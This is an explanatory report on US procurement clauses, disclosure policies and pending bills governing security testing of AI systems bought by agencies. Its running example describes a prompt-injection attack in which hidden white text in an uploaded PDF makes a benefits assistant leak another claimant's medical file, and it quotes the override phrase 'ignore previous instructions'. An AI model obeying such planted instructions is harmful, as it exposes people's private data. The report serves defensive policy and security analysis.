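# Security testing and vulnerability-disclosure clauses in government purchases of AI systems

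## What the clauses are and how a flaw gets from finder to fix

A procurement clause is a single term of the contract under which a public agency buys an AI system. Security-testing and vulnerability-disclosure clauses specify who may test the system for security flaws, who must accept reports of flaws from outsiders, and who must fix the flaws they find.

Governments put such duties into contracts because suppliers that want the work have to accept the terms. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) reports that US federal agencies award more than $760 billion in contracts a year, and that $3.3 billion went to AI capabilities in 2022. But suppliers do not always comply. The Department of Defense at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit of nine contractors found them failing to meet many of the required controls, including some of the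 most basic.

### Why an agency cannot open a purchased system alone

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI assistant that reads the documents claimants upload and answers questions about their claims. The agency's only contract is with a prime contractor. The prime contractor wrote the application, but it rents the language model from a model developer and runs everything in a cloud provider's data centres.

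An outside researcher, whom neither the agency nor its vendor has hired, opens an account and uploads a PDF containing an instruction in white text on a white page. The instruction is to fetch the file for a different claim number and include it in the answer. The assistant returns another claimant's file, including their medical history.

The agency could have authorised only part of that test itself, because it can only let people probe what it controls, and it controls little of what the researcher touched. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets out this limit for federal agencies in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*. The directive, issued in September 2020, obliges federal civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) that states which systems outsiders may test, how they may test them, where to send reports, and what the agency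 promises in return. CISA warns agencies that they may lack the authority to permit testing of the cloud infrastructure or online software they use. They must first confirm that the provider has authorised it, for instance in the contract or in a public policy of its own. If the provider refuses, the agency may not include the system in its VDP, and the directive gives it no power to make the provider adopt a policy.

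CISA's rule of thumb is to ask who would be responsible for fixing a vulnerability in the system. If the agency's own staff would fix it, the system probably belongs in the VDP. If a vendor would, the agency needs that vendor's consent. CISA concedes that this responsibility may be split, and for the benefits assistant it is split four ways.

The agency's goodwill also does not bind anyone else. Under the Justice Department's disclosure policy, posted on the U.S. Marshals Service website, third parties may decide for themselves whether to take legal action over research that involves their systems.

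So the permission has to come through the contract. The prime contractor can consent in that contract to testing of its own application. For the rest of the system, the agency can ask for a flow-down, a requirement that the prime contractor pass contract terms on to its subcontractors. A model developer that sells on standard terms to thousands of customers may well decline. The agency has the most leverage before it signs, when it can still choose another supplier.

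### Five activities that are easy to confuse

An agency that has paid for one kind of security check can easily believe it has bought another.

| Activity | Who does it | What they do | What the agency gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Assessors, usually hired | Try to defeat a system's security features within agreed limits | Findings as of the test date |
| Red teaming | A hired or in-house team | Attack as an adversary would, with a goal in mind | An account of how far the attack got |
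| VDP | Anyone who chooses to | Test what the policy allows and send in what they find | Unsolicited reports at any time |
| Bug bounty | The public or selected researchers | Look for the types of flaw the owner pays for | Reports, and a bill for the valid ones |
| Audit | An independent reviewer | Compare records and activities with the required controls | A judgement on compliance |

*Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) treats penetration testing and red teaming as separate techniques. They differ mostly in their target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes penetration testing as an attack on a system, in which testers often look for several weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. It describes a red team exercise more broadly, as a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business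 processes.

For AI, "red teaming" has a further meaning. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes a structured search for flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and with its developers. A clause that promises "red teaming" of the benefits assistant could therefore mean an attack on the agency's whole claims process, or a week of hostile prompts in the model developer's laboratory, where there is no claims database to leak.

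Under a VDP, testing happens only if someone chooses to do it. A bug bounty adds payment. CISA expects this to attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, and it may also bring more low-quality reports. CISA's directive requires agencies to have a VDP but leaves bounties optional.

CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) defines an audit as an independent review of records and activities. The prime contractor could have every required policy on file and pass an audit while the white text still worked. Audits do expose unkept promises, as the 2019 audit did, but they cost more than taking a supplier's word. Schoemaker cites a Defense Department estimate of about $37,000 a year per company for assessment and certification, compared with $14,300 for self-assessment.

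### The kinds of flaw, and who can fix them

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems with AI, defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Security clauses mostly concern a narrower class, the exploitable vulnerability, which is a flaw that a real attacker could use against the system as deployed.

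Some of these are ordinary software bugs. The prime contractor can patch an upload page that mishandles a malformed file, but only the cloud provider can fix a bug in the cloud platform.

Whoever controls the settings is responsible for configuration errors. For example, an agency employee may have left a storage folder open to the internet, which can be fixed by changing a setting rather than writing new code. CISA reminds agencies that their own poorly managed configurations can create vulnerabilities even where the provider's product has no bug.

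Hidden instructions in documents, known as prompt injection, are harder to fix. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never interprets user input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the document's text as one stream and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit what a successful attack can do.

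In the benefits assistant, for example, the application puts its own instructions and the text of the PDF into one prompt. The model's output then includes a request to the lookup tool for the other claim number. The prime contractor gave the tool access to every file, so the tool returns the file and it goes into the answer.

The model developer can train the model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, which makes the attack less likely to succeed. The prime contractor can more dependably fix the problem by making the lookup tool refuse any claim number except that of the person logged in. That check is ordinary code and works whatever the model produces. David C recommends the same principle, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. The best fix for a model flaw can therefore be outside the model. The agency can also switch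 off document uploads, or decide that the remaining risk is too high to use a language model at all.

The remedy for leaked data depends on where the data is. For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), researchers got applications to reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and reported the problem to the hosting platforms and 368 individual developers. Some developers removed personal information from their prompts, and the maker of a travel-planning application cancelled an access key that its prompt had exposed. The weakness that let prompts leak was in the platforms, and the researchers were still waiting to hear about fixes there. If the leaked data is in the model's training set, deleting it from a prompt does not help, and the company that trained the model may have to retrain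 it.

Tampered data or components can enter through the developer's original training data, extra data the prime contractor used to adapt the model, or a software library either of them took from elsewhere. Only the party that brought in the bad material can remove it at the source. The prime contractor can roll back to an earlier version or change models, and the agency can do little except insist on a fix.

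*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* describes possible repairs that include changes to prompts, safety policies, retrieval filters, stored memories, model versions, tool permissions and data sources, and, for some incidents, retraining or withdrawing a model. No single company in the benefits example controls all of these, so a clause that binds only the prime contractor covers only the repairs that contractor can make.

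### The chain from permission to fewer exploitable vulnerabilities

For a clause to improve security, a whole sequence has to run to its end:

permission → testing → report → triage → remediation → fewer exploitable vulnerabilities

Triage means sorting incoming reports into valid, duplicate and invalid, and ranking the valid ones. Remediation means removing a flaw or blocking its use, and checking that this worked.

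Outside testing leads to a fix only if every step succeeds, so the steps' success rates multiply. If each of the five steps from permission to remediation succeeded for four flaws in five, independently of the others, about a third of flaws would be fixed (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If any one step never succeeded, outside testing under the clause would lead to no fixes, however well the agency ran the other steps. The vendor's testers might still find the flaws on their own.

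If the prime contractor refuses permission for testing, the agency has to leave the assistant out of its vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP). CISA does not regard a person who knowingly tests an excluded system as acting in good faith, so the exclusion deters careful researchers but not criminals.

Researchers who have permission to test may still be unable to do so. The upload page is behind a login, and an outsider without a claim may have no way in unless the agency offers test accounts. A narrow scope also limits testing. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, advises suppliers to set the widest scope they can, since attackers ignore arbitrary boundaries. It also says researchers should exploit a flaw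 only as far as they must to confirm it. If a flaw exposes uploaded files, opening one stranger's file is enough to confirm it.

The researcher looking at that file now has to work out where to report the flaw, but nothing on the page shows whose part of the system failed. CISA's template policy directs people who find flaws in a vendor's system to the vendor's own disclosure policy, "if any". Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. They also saw little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness. If a report doesn't reach someone who can act on it, claimants can end up worse off than if nobody had looked for flaws. CISA warns that a researcher who gets no useful reply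 may publish the flaw, and attackers could then use it before anyone has fixed it.

A report that does arrive joins many others, a good number of them unimportant or invalid by CISA's own account. In July 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing on disclosure policy, carried the headline that "AI-scale disclosure" was overwhelming maintainers, the people who look after software projects. A sound report can also fail because it lacks detail. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the location and how the user reached it, whether through a website, a direct programming connection or another company's product. Most forms collect only the model's name. A claimant using the benefits portal may not know even that, so the prime contractor has to supply it.

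CISA's directive makes agencies set target times for resolving reports but imposes no deadline for a fix. Fixes are often delayed, even for flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of those in CISA's catalogue of such flaws, with a median time of 43 days, according to Verizon figures in Digital Today's *US government cuts deadline to 3 days for top AI-era cyber flaws*. Those figures cover security flaws in general, and a fix that needs three companies to cooperate is unlikely to go faster.

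The system may still be exploitable after the ticket is closed. For example, the prime contractor might block documents that contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions". David C cautions against such filters because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. The filter would stop the researcher's PDF but miss a reworded one, whereas the check on the lookup tool would stop both. A fix that relies on one model version's resistance to hidden instructions may also fail in the next version, and only repeating the original attack will reveal that.

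For the same reasons, the number of reports is a poor measure of security. A less secure product draws more reports, but the number also rises when more people look or a bounty starts to pay, and falls when researchers give up on an agency that never answers. Incident counts mislead too. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its 2026 list for language-model applications, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says security teams fight prompt injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. The benefits agency would learn more by uploading new hostile documents after the fix and checking whether the system returns anyone else's file.

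## Who must accept vulnerability reports under US law

US federal civilian agencies must accept vulnerability reports from anyone. No general rule requires the same of the companies that supply those agencies. If the benefits agency is federal, the researcher with the white-text PDF can rely on it to have an address for reports, but the prime contractor, the model developer and the cloud provider may have none. The House of Representatives has voted more than once to extend the duty to contractors, but the change has not become law.

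### What agencies must do

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01 of 2 September 2020 requires federal agencies to accept vulnerability reports. It does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

CISA wanted agencies to be able to receive reports before they invited any. By 2 October 2020 each agency had to register a security contact for every .gov domain it held, and the staff who read that mailbox had to be able to triage what came in. By 1 March 2021 it had to publish a VDP on its main website. The policy must include:

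- the systems in scope, with at least one live system that people can reach over the internet
- the types of testing that the agency allows or rules out, and a ban on passing any personal information to third parties
- where to send reports and what to put in them, with a clear statement that reporters may stay anonymous
- a promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over research that the agency judges to be a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and to treat that research as authorised
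- when a reporter can expect an acknowledgement, and a pledge to be as open as possible about the repair
- the date of issue.

CISA also set limits to keep agencies from weakening their policies. Agencies may not restrict testing to vetted people or US citizens, because criminals of every nationality already attack public systems. They may ask a researcher to delay publication for a reasonable time, but CISA considers a delay much longer than 90 days unreasonable. They may not submit the reports to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Researchers might well not report a flaw if they suspected that an intelligence agency would exploit it.

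Any system an agency launched after publishing its policy had to be in scope immediately. From 1 June 2021 agencies had to add at least one older system every 90 days, and by 2 September 2022 they had to cover all their internet-accessible systems. CISA counts mobile apps, test versions and systems exposed by mistake as internet-accessible.

Agencies also need written procedures for tracking each report, judging its impact and checking whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. Agencies set their own target times, but CISA recommends acknowledging a report within three business days, assessing it within seven days and resolving it within 90. It allows more time for complex cases that involve several parties, which would often include reports about the benefits assistant.

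### Systems that vendors run

CISA's definition includes systems that a company operates on an agency's behalf, so the agency's VDP should cover the benefits assistant from the day it launches. But a vendor can keep the assistant out by refusing consent to testing, so the 2022 deadline for covering every system has an exception. An AI system that depends on a rented model and a rented cloud may well fall under that exception.

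Even then, an agency must have a way to pass security concerns to the provider, and CISA will help it find a contact if it has none. The agency must also tell CISA immediately about any credible report of a new flaw in commercial software or services that is likely to affect others. If the white-text attack worked because of a weakness in a model that thousands of organisations rent, the agency would have to alert CISA, which could approach the developer and warn other users. However, the directive does not require the developer to read the report.

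### The 2020 Act and the standards behind it

Congress took a step towards having contractors accept vulnerability reports in the Internet of Things (IoT) Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which became law in December 2020. Despite the Act's name, its sections 5 and 6 concern information systems generally as well as connected devices such as cameras and sensors.

Section 5 gave NIST 180 days to write guidelines for agencies on receiving, coordinating and publishing information about flaws in their systems. In the same period, NIST was to write guidelines for contractors that supply information systems to agencies, and for their subcontractors at every tier, on receiving reports of flaws and sharing information about fixes. Section 6 gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, two years to develop policies for dealing with flaws in agency systems.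 It also provided for any necessary changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing.

NIST published its final guidelines in May 2023, almost two years after the deadline, as Special Publication 800-216, *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines*. They describe a two-level system in which disclosure offices close to the agencies' systems receive reports and manage them until the vulnerabilities are fixed. A Federal Coordination Body links those offices, so that a report about software used by several agencies can reach offices beyond the first to receive it.

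Guidelines of this kind bind a company only if its contract says so, which helps reconcile two statements that seem to conflict. Representative Gerald Connolly said in the House in March 2025 that contractors and subcontractors providing information systems to agencies already had disclosure policies (*Congressional Record*, 2025). Senator Mark Warner's office (2024) had written in a summary of the *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2024* that no federal rule required civilian or defence contractors to have them. Many suppliers may well have adopted policies even though no general rule required them to.

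NIST and CISA both drew on two international standards. ISO/IEC 29147, on vulnerability disclosure, covers how an organisation receives reports, replies to the people who sent them and tells users about a fix. ISO/IEC 30111, on vulnerability handling, covers the work inside the organisation, from confirming the flaw to releasing the repair. If the prime contractor followed both, it would acknowledge the researcher's PDF under ISO/IEC 29147. It would then follow ISO/IEC 30111 to reproduce the leak, trace it to the lookup tool and fix the tool. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

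### What H.R. 872 would change

A bill before the US Congress, the *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025*, would turn this advice into contract terms. Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina sponsored it in the House as H.R. 872. The bill would require officials to rewrite the purchasing rules in two stages, but would not itself impose a duty on contractors.

In the first stage, OMB would have 180 days from enactment to review what the FAR requires of contractors' disclosure programmes and recommend changes. It would have to consult CISA, NIST and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. OMB would have to design the changes so that contractors adopt a VDP consistent with NIST's guidelines.

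The FAR Council, which maintains the rulebook, would have 180 days from receiving the recommendations to review them and update the FAR "as necessary". As far as practicable, the new terms would have to match sections 5 and 6 of the 2020 Act and the two ISO standards, or another suitable standard in wide use.

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 and everyone took all the time allowed, OMB would report on 29 June 2027 and the Council would finish on 26 December 2027. The bill has no penalty for lateness, and NIST's experience with its own 180-day deadline suggests the rules could take longer. New FAR clauses normally apply only to later contracts, so the benefits agency's existing contract would probably not change.

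The Defense Department has its own supplement to the FAR, which the Secretary of Defense would have to review within 180 days of enactment. Revisions would be due 180 days after OMB finishes the government-wide review, so a delay at OMB would also delay the defence rules.

Mace told the House that the bill was for contractors with access to federal systems or data, but its definition of "covered contractor" is wider. It covers anyone whose contract reaches the simplified acquisition threshold, the value below which agencies can use quicker buying procedures (adjusted to $350,000 in October 2025). It also covers anyone who uses, operates, manages or maintains a federal information system on an agency's behalf, whatever the contract is worth. The definition would include a company with a $400,000 contract to refurbish offices and one that runs a $50,000 chatbot for an agency. The refurbishment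 company's duty would extend only to the systems it uses for the contract.

The head of an agency could waive the requirement if the agency's chief information officer found this necessary for national security or research purposes. Two congressional committees would have to receive the reasons for the waiver and its length within 30 days. The Defense Department's chief information officer would have a similar power. The bill does not define "research purposes", so an agency might try to claim a waiver for an AI system it is piloting.

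Warner introduced the Senate companion, S. 1899, on 22 May 2025. It has the same title and the same two stages as the House bill, but differs in some important ways.

| | H.R. 872, as the House passed it | S. 1899, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | To "receive" information about potential vulnerabilities | To "solicit and address" it |
| Systems | Those a contractor owns or controls, "in performance of the contract" | Those the contractor owns or controls and uses "in performance of a Federal contract" |
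| Defence supplement | A separate review and revision | No provision |
| Funding | No provision | No additional money |

A contractor could arguably meet a duty only to receive reports by setting up a mailbox and ignoring what arrives. The Senate wording would require the contractor to deal with the reports. Under the House bill, the FAR Council could require some handling of reports, since ISO/IEC 30111 covers it, but the Council would have considerable freedom to decide how much to require.

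Neither version would give anyone permission to test. CISA's directive requires agencies' policies to authorise good-faith research, whereas a contractor's duty under the bill concerns information that someone already has. The prime contractor could accept the researcher's report and still object to how the researcher obtained the information. The FAR Council might add an authorisation to match the process for federal systems, but it would not have to. Without one, the researcher's legal position would depend on computer-crime law and the contractor's terms.

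### Whether the bill would reach the AI model

The prime contractor in the benefits example would clearly be a covered contractor because it operates the assistant for the agency. It owns the upload page and the lookup tool, so it would have to accept reports about flaws in either.

The model was developed by another company, which has a contract only with the prime contractor. The bill uses the definition of "contractor" in an existing statute on contract disputes, which is a party to a contract with the federal government. The bill also does not require contractors to pass their obligations on to subcontractors, although section 5 of the 2020 Act expressly mentions subcontractors at every tier. On the most natural reading, the developer would have no duty to accept the report.

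The prime contractor would still have to accept the researcher's report. The duty covers vulnerabilities "relating to" a contractor's system, and the white-text attack certainly relates to the assistant, even if the weakness is in the rented model. The contractor would not have to forward the report to the model's developer, so other customers of the same model might never benefit.

If the prime contractor downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own servers, it would control the model and the duty would cover it. If the rented model's developer held a large federal contract of its own, the answer could depend on the bill's wording. The House wording ties the duty to systems used for "the contract", which probably means the developer's own contract. The Senate's "a Federal contract" could be read to include the benefits contract too, which would extend the duty to the rented model.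 An agency should not rely on this difference in wording when it could write a flow-down clause.

A model flaw counts as a "security vulnerability" only if it could help someone defeat a security control. The bill uses the Homeland Security Act's definition, which covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could do so. Security controls are measures that protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information.

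The white-text attack fits this definition well because it gets around the restriction that claimants see only their own files. It should not matter that the weakness lies in how a model responds to text rather than in a coding error. But if the assistant gave a claimant the wrong appeal deadline, that would fall outside the definition, however serious the consequences for the claimant, because nobody would have defeated a security control. A prompt that made the assistant produce insults would probably fall outside too, because a filter for offensive language does not protect the system or its data. A leaked system prompt is harder to classify. The leak would surely count if the prompt contained an access key, but the contractor could reasonably argue that it did not count if the prompt contained only instructions about tone.

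A contract that uses the bill's definition would therefore cover many prompt-injection attacks but leave out much of what AI researchers report as flaws. An agency that also wants reports about harmful or unreliable answers needs to add separate contract language covering them.

### The case for the bill and its cost

Supporters argue that contractors hold the same sensitive data as agencies and should also have to accept vulnerability reports. In the House debate, Mace said there are more than 11 million federal contracts a year. Connolly said more than 29,000 vulnerabilities were added to the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, in 2023. He argued that companies with a process for accepting reports can act on such discoveries before attackers do.

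Warner's office gave the 2014 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, as its main example. Attackers breached two contractors, USIS and KeyPoint, which did background checks and had access to the agency's servers. This is good evidence that contractors can be a way into government systems, but weaker evidence for disclosure policies, because it does not show that a researcher had found a relevant flaw and had nowhere to report it.

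The bill does not require contractors to alert agencies to vulnerabilities, although Representative James Comer, who brought it to the floor, also said it would help them do so more quickly. Warner's office said the 2024 version would let researchers report directly to a contractor without also reporting to a federal agency. The benefits agency could therefore remain unaware that its assistant had leaked files unless the FAR Council, or the agency's own contract, required the prime contractor to tell it.

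The main objection is cost. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup says H.R. 872 could create new compliance costs that feed into contract prices, and could burden smaller contractors disproportionately. It gives no figures and notes that the bill's text comes without a cost estimate. The concern is still plausible, because the contract threshold excludes small purchases but not small companies. A ten-person firm with one $400,000 contract would have the same duty as a multinational.

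The Senate's wording, under which contractors must "address" reports, would create more work for small firms than the House's "receive", but it is also much more likely to lead to repairs. Receiving reports takes little work. CISA tells agencies that a shared mailbox does not need staff around the clock, provided someone responds within a few business days, and a small firm could do the same. Sorting reports and fixing flaws take longer. A firm that received two reports a week and spent three hours on each would spend about 310 hours a year before repairing anything. A sensible compromise would be to let small firms share a reporting service while keeping the duty to act on valid reports.

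### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The proposal has had little open opposition in the House. The Oversight Committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 0 in 2024, and the House then included it in its defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2025. Congress passes such a bill nearly every year, so it is a useful place to attach measures that have stalled on their own. A Senate committee sent the 2024 version by Warner and James Lankford to the full Senate on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended. Neither the House measure nor the Senate bill became law.

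The House passed H.R. 872 on 3 March 2025 without a recorded vote, under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The bill then went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. It and S. 1899 were both still there in autumn 2026, according to PolicySoup and Modern Action, another site that tracks legislation. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

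Supporters have meanwhile kept trying to pass the proposal through the defence bill. In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee added Mace's text to the bill for fiscal year 2026, as Sara Friedman reported in *House authorizers advance major defense policy bill* (2025). The text was section 1514 of the draft described in GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. That attempt evidently failed too, because Mace offered the proposal again in June 2026.

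Her new amendment, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #4* (2026), repeats H.R. 872 almost word for word. In one small change, a company with a contract below the threshold would be covered only if it operates, manages or maintains a federal information system on an agency's behalf, and no longer if it merely uses one. The proposal is section 1507 of the committee's version of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 1502 would separately set up a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

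The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Senate's version had stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50–46. According to MeriTalk, opponents objected to military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending, neither of which relates to vulnerability reports. The bill was still not law on 5 December 2026, so an agency buying an AI system must itself negotiate the supplier's duty to accept reports.

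## Testing rights in US federal AI contracts

GSAR 552.239-7001 is the closest thing to a standard federal contract term on testing AI systems. It comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government. The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system and stop using it at any time. It does not appear to let outside researchers test the system or to require a VDP.

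### From the March draft to the final text

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026. It applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Contractors objected, and GSA published a revision on 17 June. In the accompanying notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments by 3 August and left open whether it would act by deviation, formal rulemaking or both.

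In late September GSA added the final clause to memo RGO-2026-01, its running collection of class deviations, which are agency-wide departures from the purchasing regulations that take effect before formal rulemaking. According to the memo's July issue, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), GSA's buyers may use new text immediately, must use it from a set date, and keep using it until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. For the AI clause, that date was 19 October 2026. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so an agency that bought its assistant in 2025 may have none of these rights.

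GSA intended the clause for its government-wide purchasing programmes, such as the Federal Supply Schedule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The benefits agency should get the clause if it buys its assistant through one of these programmes, but would have to copy the terms into its own contract if it runs its own competition.

| Term | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
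| Purchases covered | AI capabilities | Those where a large language model (LLM) processes government data, with exceptions | Those where an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Notice of a breach of the clause | No separate duty | Within 72 hours, for any known breach | Within 72 hours, for a material breach |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | The same | The same |
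| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Companies below the prime contractor | Prime contractor answers for them all | Separate clauses for four roles | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cap on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage for the contracting officer to fill in | 25% of the affected order |

GSA gave only general reasons for the changes. A spokesperson said the aims were to cut duplicate compliance work, clarify contractors' duties and make the clause commercially workable (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, FedScoop, 2026). Koses wrote that GSA did not expect to publish marked-up comparisons of its rules, and encouraged readers to compare versions with AI tools.

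The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that GSA's June draft treated contractors as if they owned and ran the model. Most contractors rent the model, cannot see its training data, and may learn that it has changed only when the developer publishes release notes. Many of the final clause's softer terms address this complaint.

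### What the government may test

The March draft let the government run automated assessments of the AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks". They could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. The final text, as quoted by Will, has the same list. The list does not mention security, but an agency can test for it as another factor.

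The right covers the system as deployed, which for the benefits assistant should include the lookup tool as well as the model. This matters because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model does not show how the service the buyer will use behaves, as Zava (2026) explains to private buyers in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

Automation helps because a language model does not respond identically every time. Suppose each hostile document independently has a 1 percent chance of making the assistant leak a file. Uploading 20 documents by hand would have an 18 percent chance of producing at least one leak, while uploading 300 with a script would have a 95 percent chance. But the word "automated" may also limit which tests are allowed. A skilled tester who spends a week improvising attacks is not obviously running an automated benchmark, so an agency that wants red teaming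 should ask for it separately.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the government may test. The March draft referred to assessing the "AI system", while the final text refers to "the LLM". A narrow reading of "the LLM" would exclude the lookup tool. The wider reading is more natural, because the June draft's title used "LLMs" as shorthand for whole AI systems built on language models, and Zava describes the final right as covering the deployed system. The March draft also referred to the system as configured "for government users", and claimants are not government users. An agency buying a public-facing assistant would be wise to name the public website and every connected tool in its order.

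The agency needs access to the system to run such tests. Under the March version, the contractor "must provide" tools and interfaces for automated testing of the live system. Zava reports that the final version required only best efforts to provide them. This is still a real obligation, but the contractor could argue that it had met that duty if the model developer refused to cooperate. Zava suggests trying out the testing access during the pilot, when the buyer can still back out.

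#### Who owns the tests

Under the March draft, the government's benchmarks, test data and methods counted as Government Data, and the government did not have to disclose them. The June revision also allowed undisclosed benchmarks, according to Alston & Bird. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to disclose the benchmarks when it awards a contract.

An agency has a good security reason to keep its hostile test documents secret, because a contractor that has them in advance can block those documents and leave the flaw in place. But a contractor cannot repair a failure it knows nothing about, or dispute a badly designed test. The June draft took a middle course on the "unbiased AI principles" that a 2025 executive order requires of models the government buys. If the government found that a model broke them, it had to disclose enough for the contractor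 to understand the finding and act on it, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The same approach would suit security tests. The agency could hand over the documents that caused a leak and keep the rest secret for retesting.

Government ownership of the test documents could limit their use in fixing the flaws they reveal. The March draft prohibited anyone from using Government Data to train or improve a model, and the test documents were Government Data. The prime contractor could still use a failed test to repair the agency's lookup tool, since that is part of performing the contract. However, the model developer needed the contracting officer's written approval to use the same document to train its model to resist hidden instructions. A repair written specifically for the agency might also count as a "Custom Development", which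 the contractor could not use for other customers without permission.

The Coalition also warned that, under the June draft's feedback rules, a contractor that found a defect while working for the government could not use the finding to fix its commercial product. This somewhat overstates the restriction, which applied only to feedback containing government data and confidential information. A contractor could often describe the flaw without either. Still, an agency that wants other users of the same model to benefit should give contractors advance permission to use feedback for security repairs.

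The June revision also let contractors withhold proprietary source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and trade secrets. The government can therefore attack the system from outside and request existing documents, but it cannot insist on reading the code. Some flaws, such as an access check that fails only for one rare type of claim, are much easier to find by reading the code than by submitting documents to the system.

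### Notices of incidents, breaches and changes

Both drafts required the contractor to report a security incident to the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor also had to complete CISA's incident form, send daily updates until it had resolved the incident, and keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days.

The drafts took their definition of an incident from federal information security law. It covers events that actually or imminently endanger information or a system without lawful authority, and violations or imminent threats of violation of law or security policy. A vulnerability report does not automatically count as an incident. If the researcher's PDF exposed a stranger's medical history, the contractor would almost certainly have an incident to report. If the researcher had only noticed that the lookup tool accepted any claim number and stopped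 there, the contractor might treat the report as routine and never tell the agency. An agency that wants to hear about flaws before someone exploits them needs a separate requirement that the contractor pass on vulnerability reports.

The Coalition objected that contractors already report incidents under defence rules, CISA directives and FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation programme for cloud services. It asked for a single reporting trigger for all of them. The drafts had already given FedRAMP's procedures priority where they conflicted with the drafts' own. The Coalition also wanted a separate definition of an AI incident, which would help in cases such as a hidden instruction that changes an assistant's answer without exposing any data.

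The June version's other 72-hour notice requirement, which covered "any known non-adherence" to the clause, drew a stronger objection. The Coalition said contractors would have to report trivial paperwork errors, and asked GSA to remove the requirement or limit it to risks to government data. The final clause requires notice only of a material violation, according to the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This should spare contracting officers many minor notices, but the contractor is the first to judge what is material. For security, an agency could limit that discretion by stating in its order that any failure of access controls is material.

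The requirement to report weakened safeguards changed little. The contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially reduces safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or that makes outputs less truthful. It must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any negative effects found. As Zava points out, the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice is not advance warning. If the developer made an unannounced update to its model on 1 March and the contractor noticed on 20 April that the model followed hidden instructions more often, the agency might not hear until 27 April, 57 days after the update.

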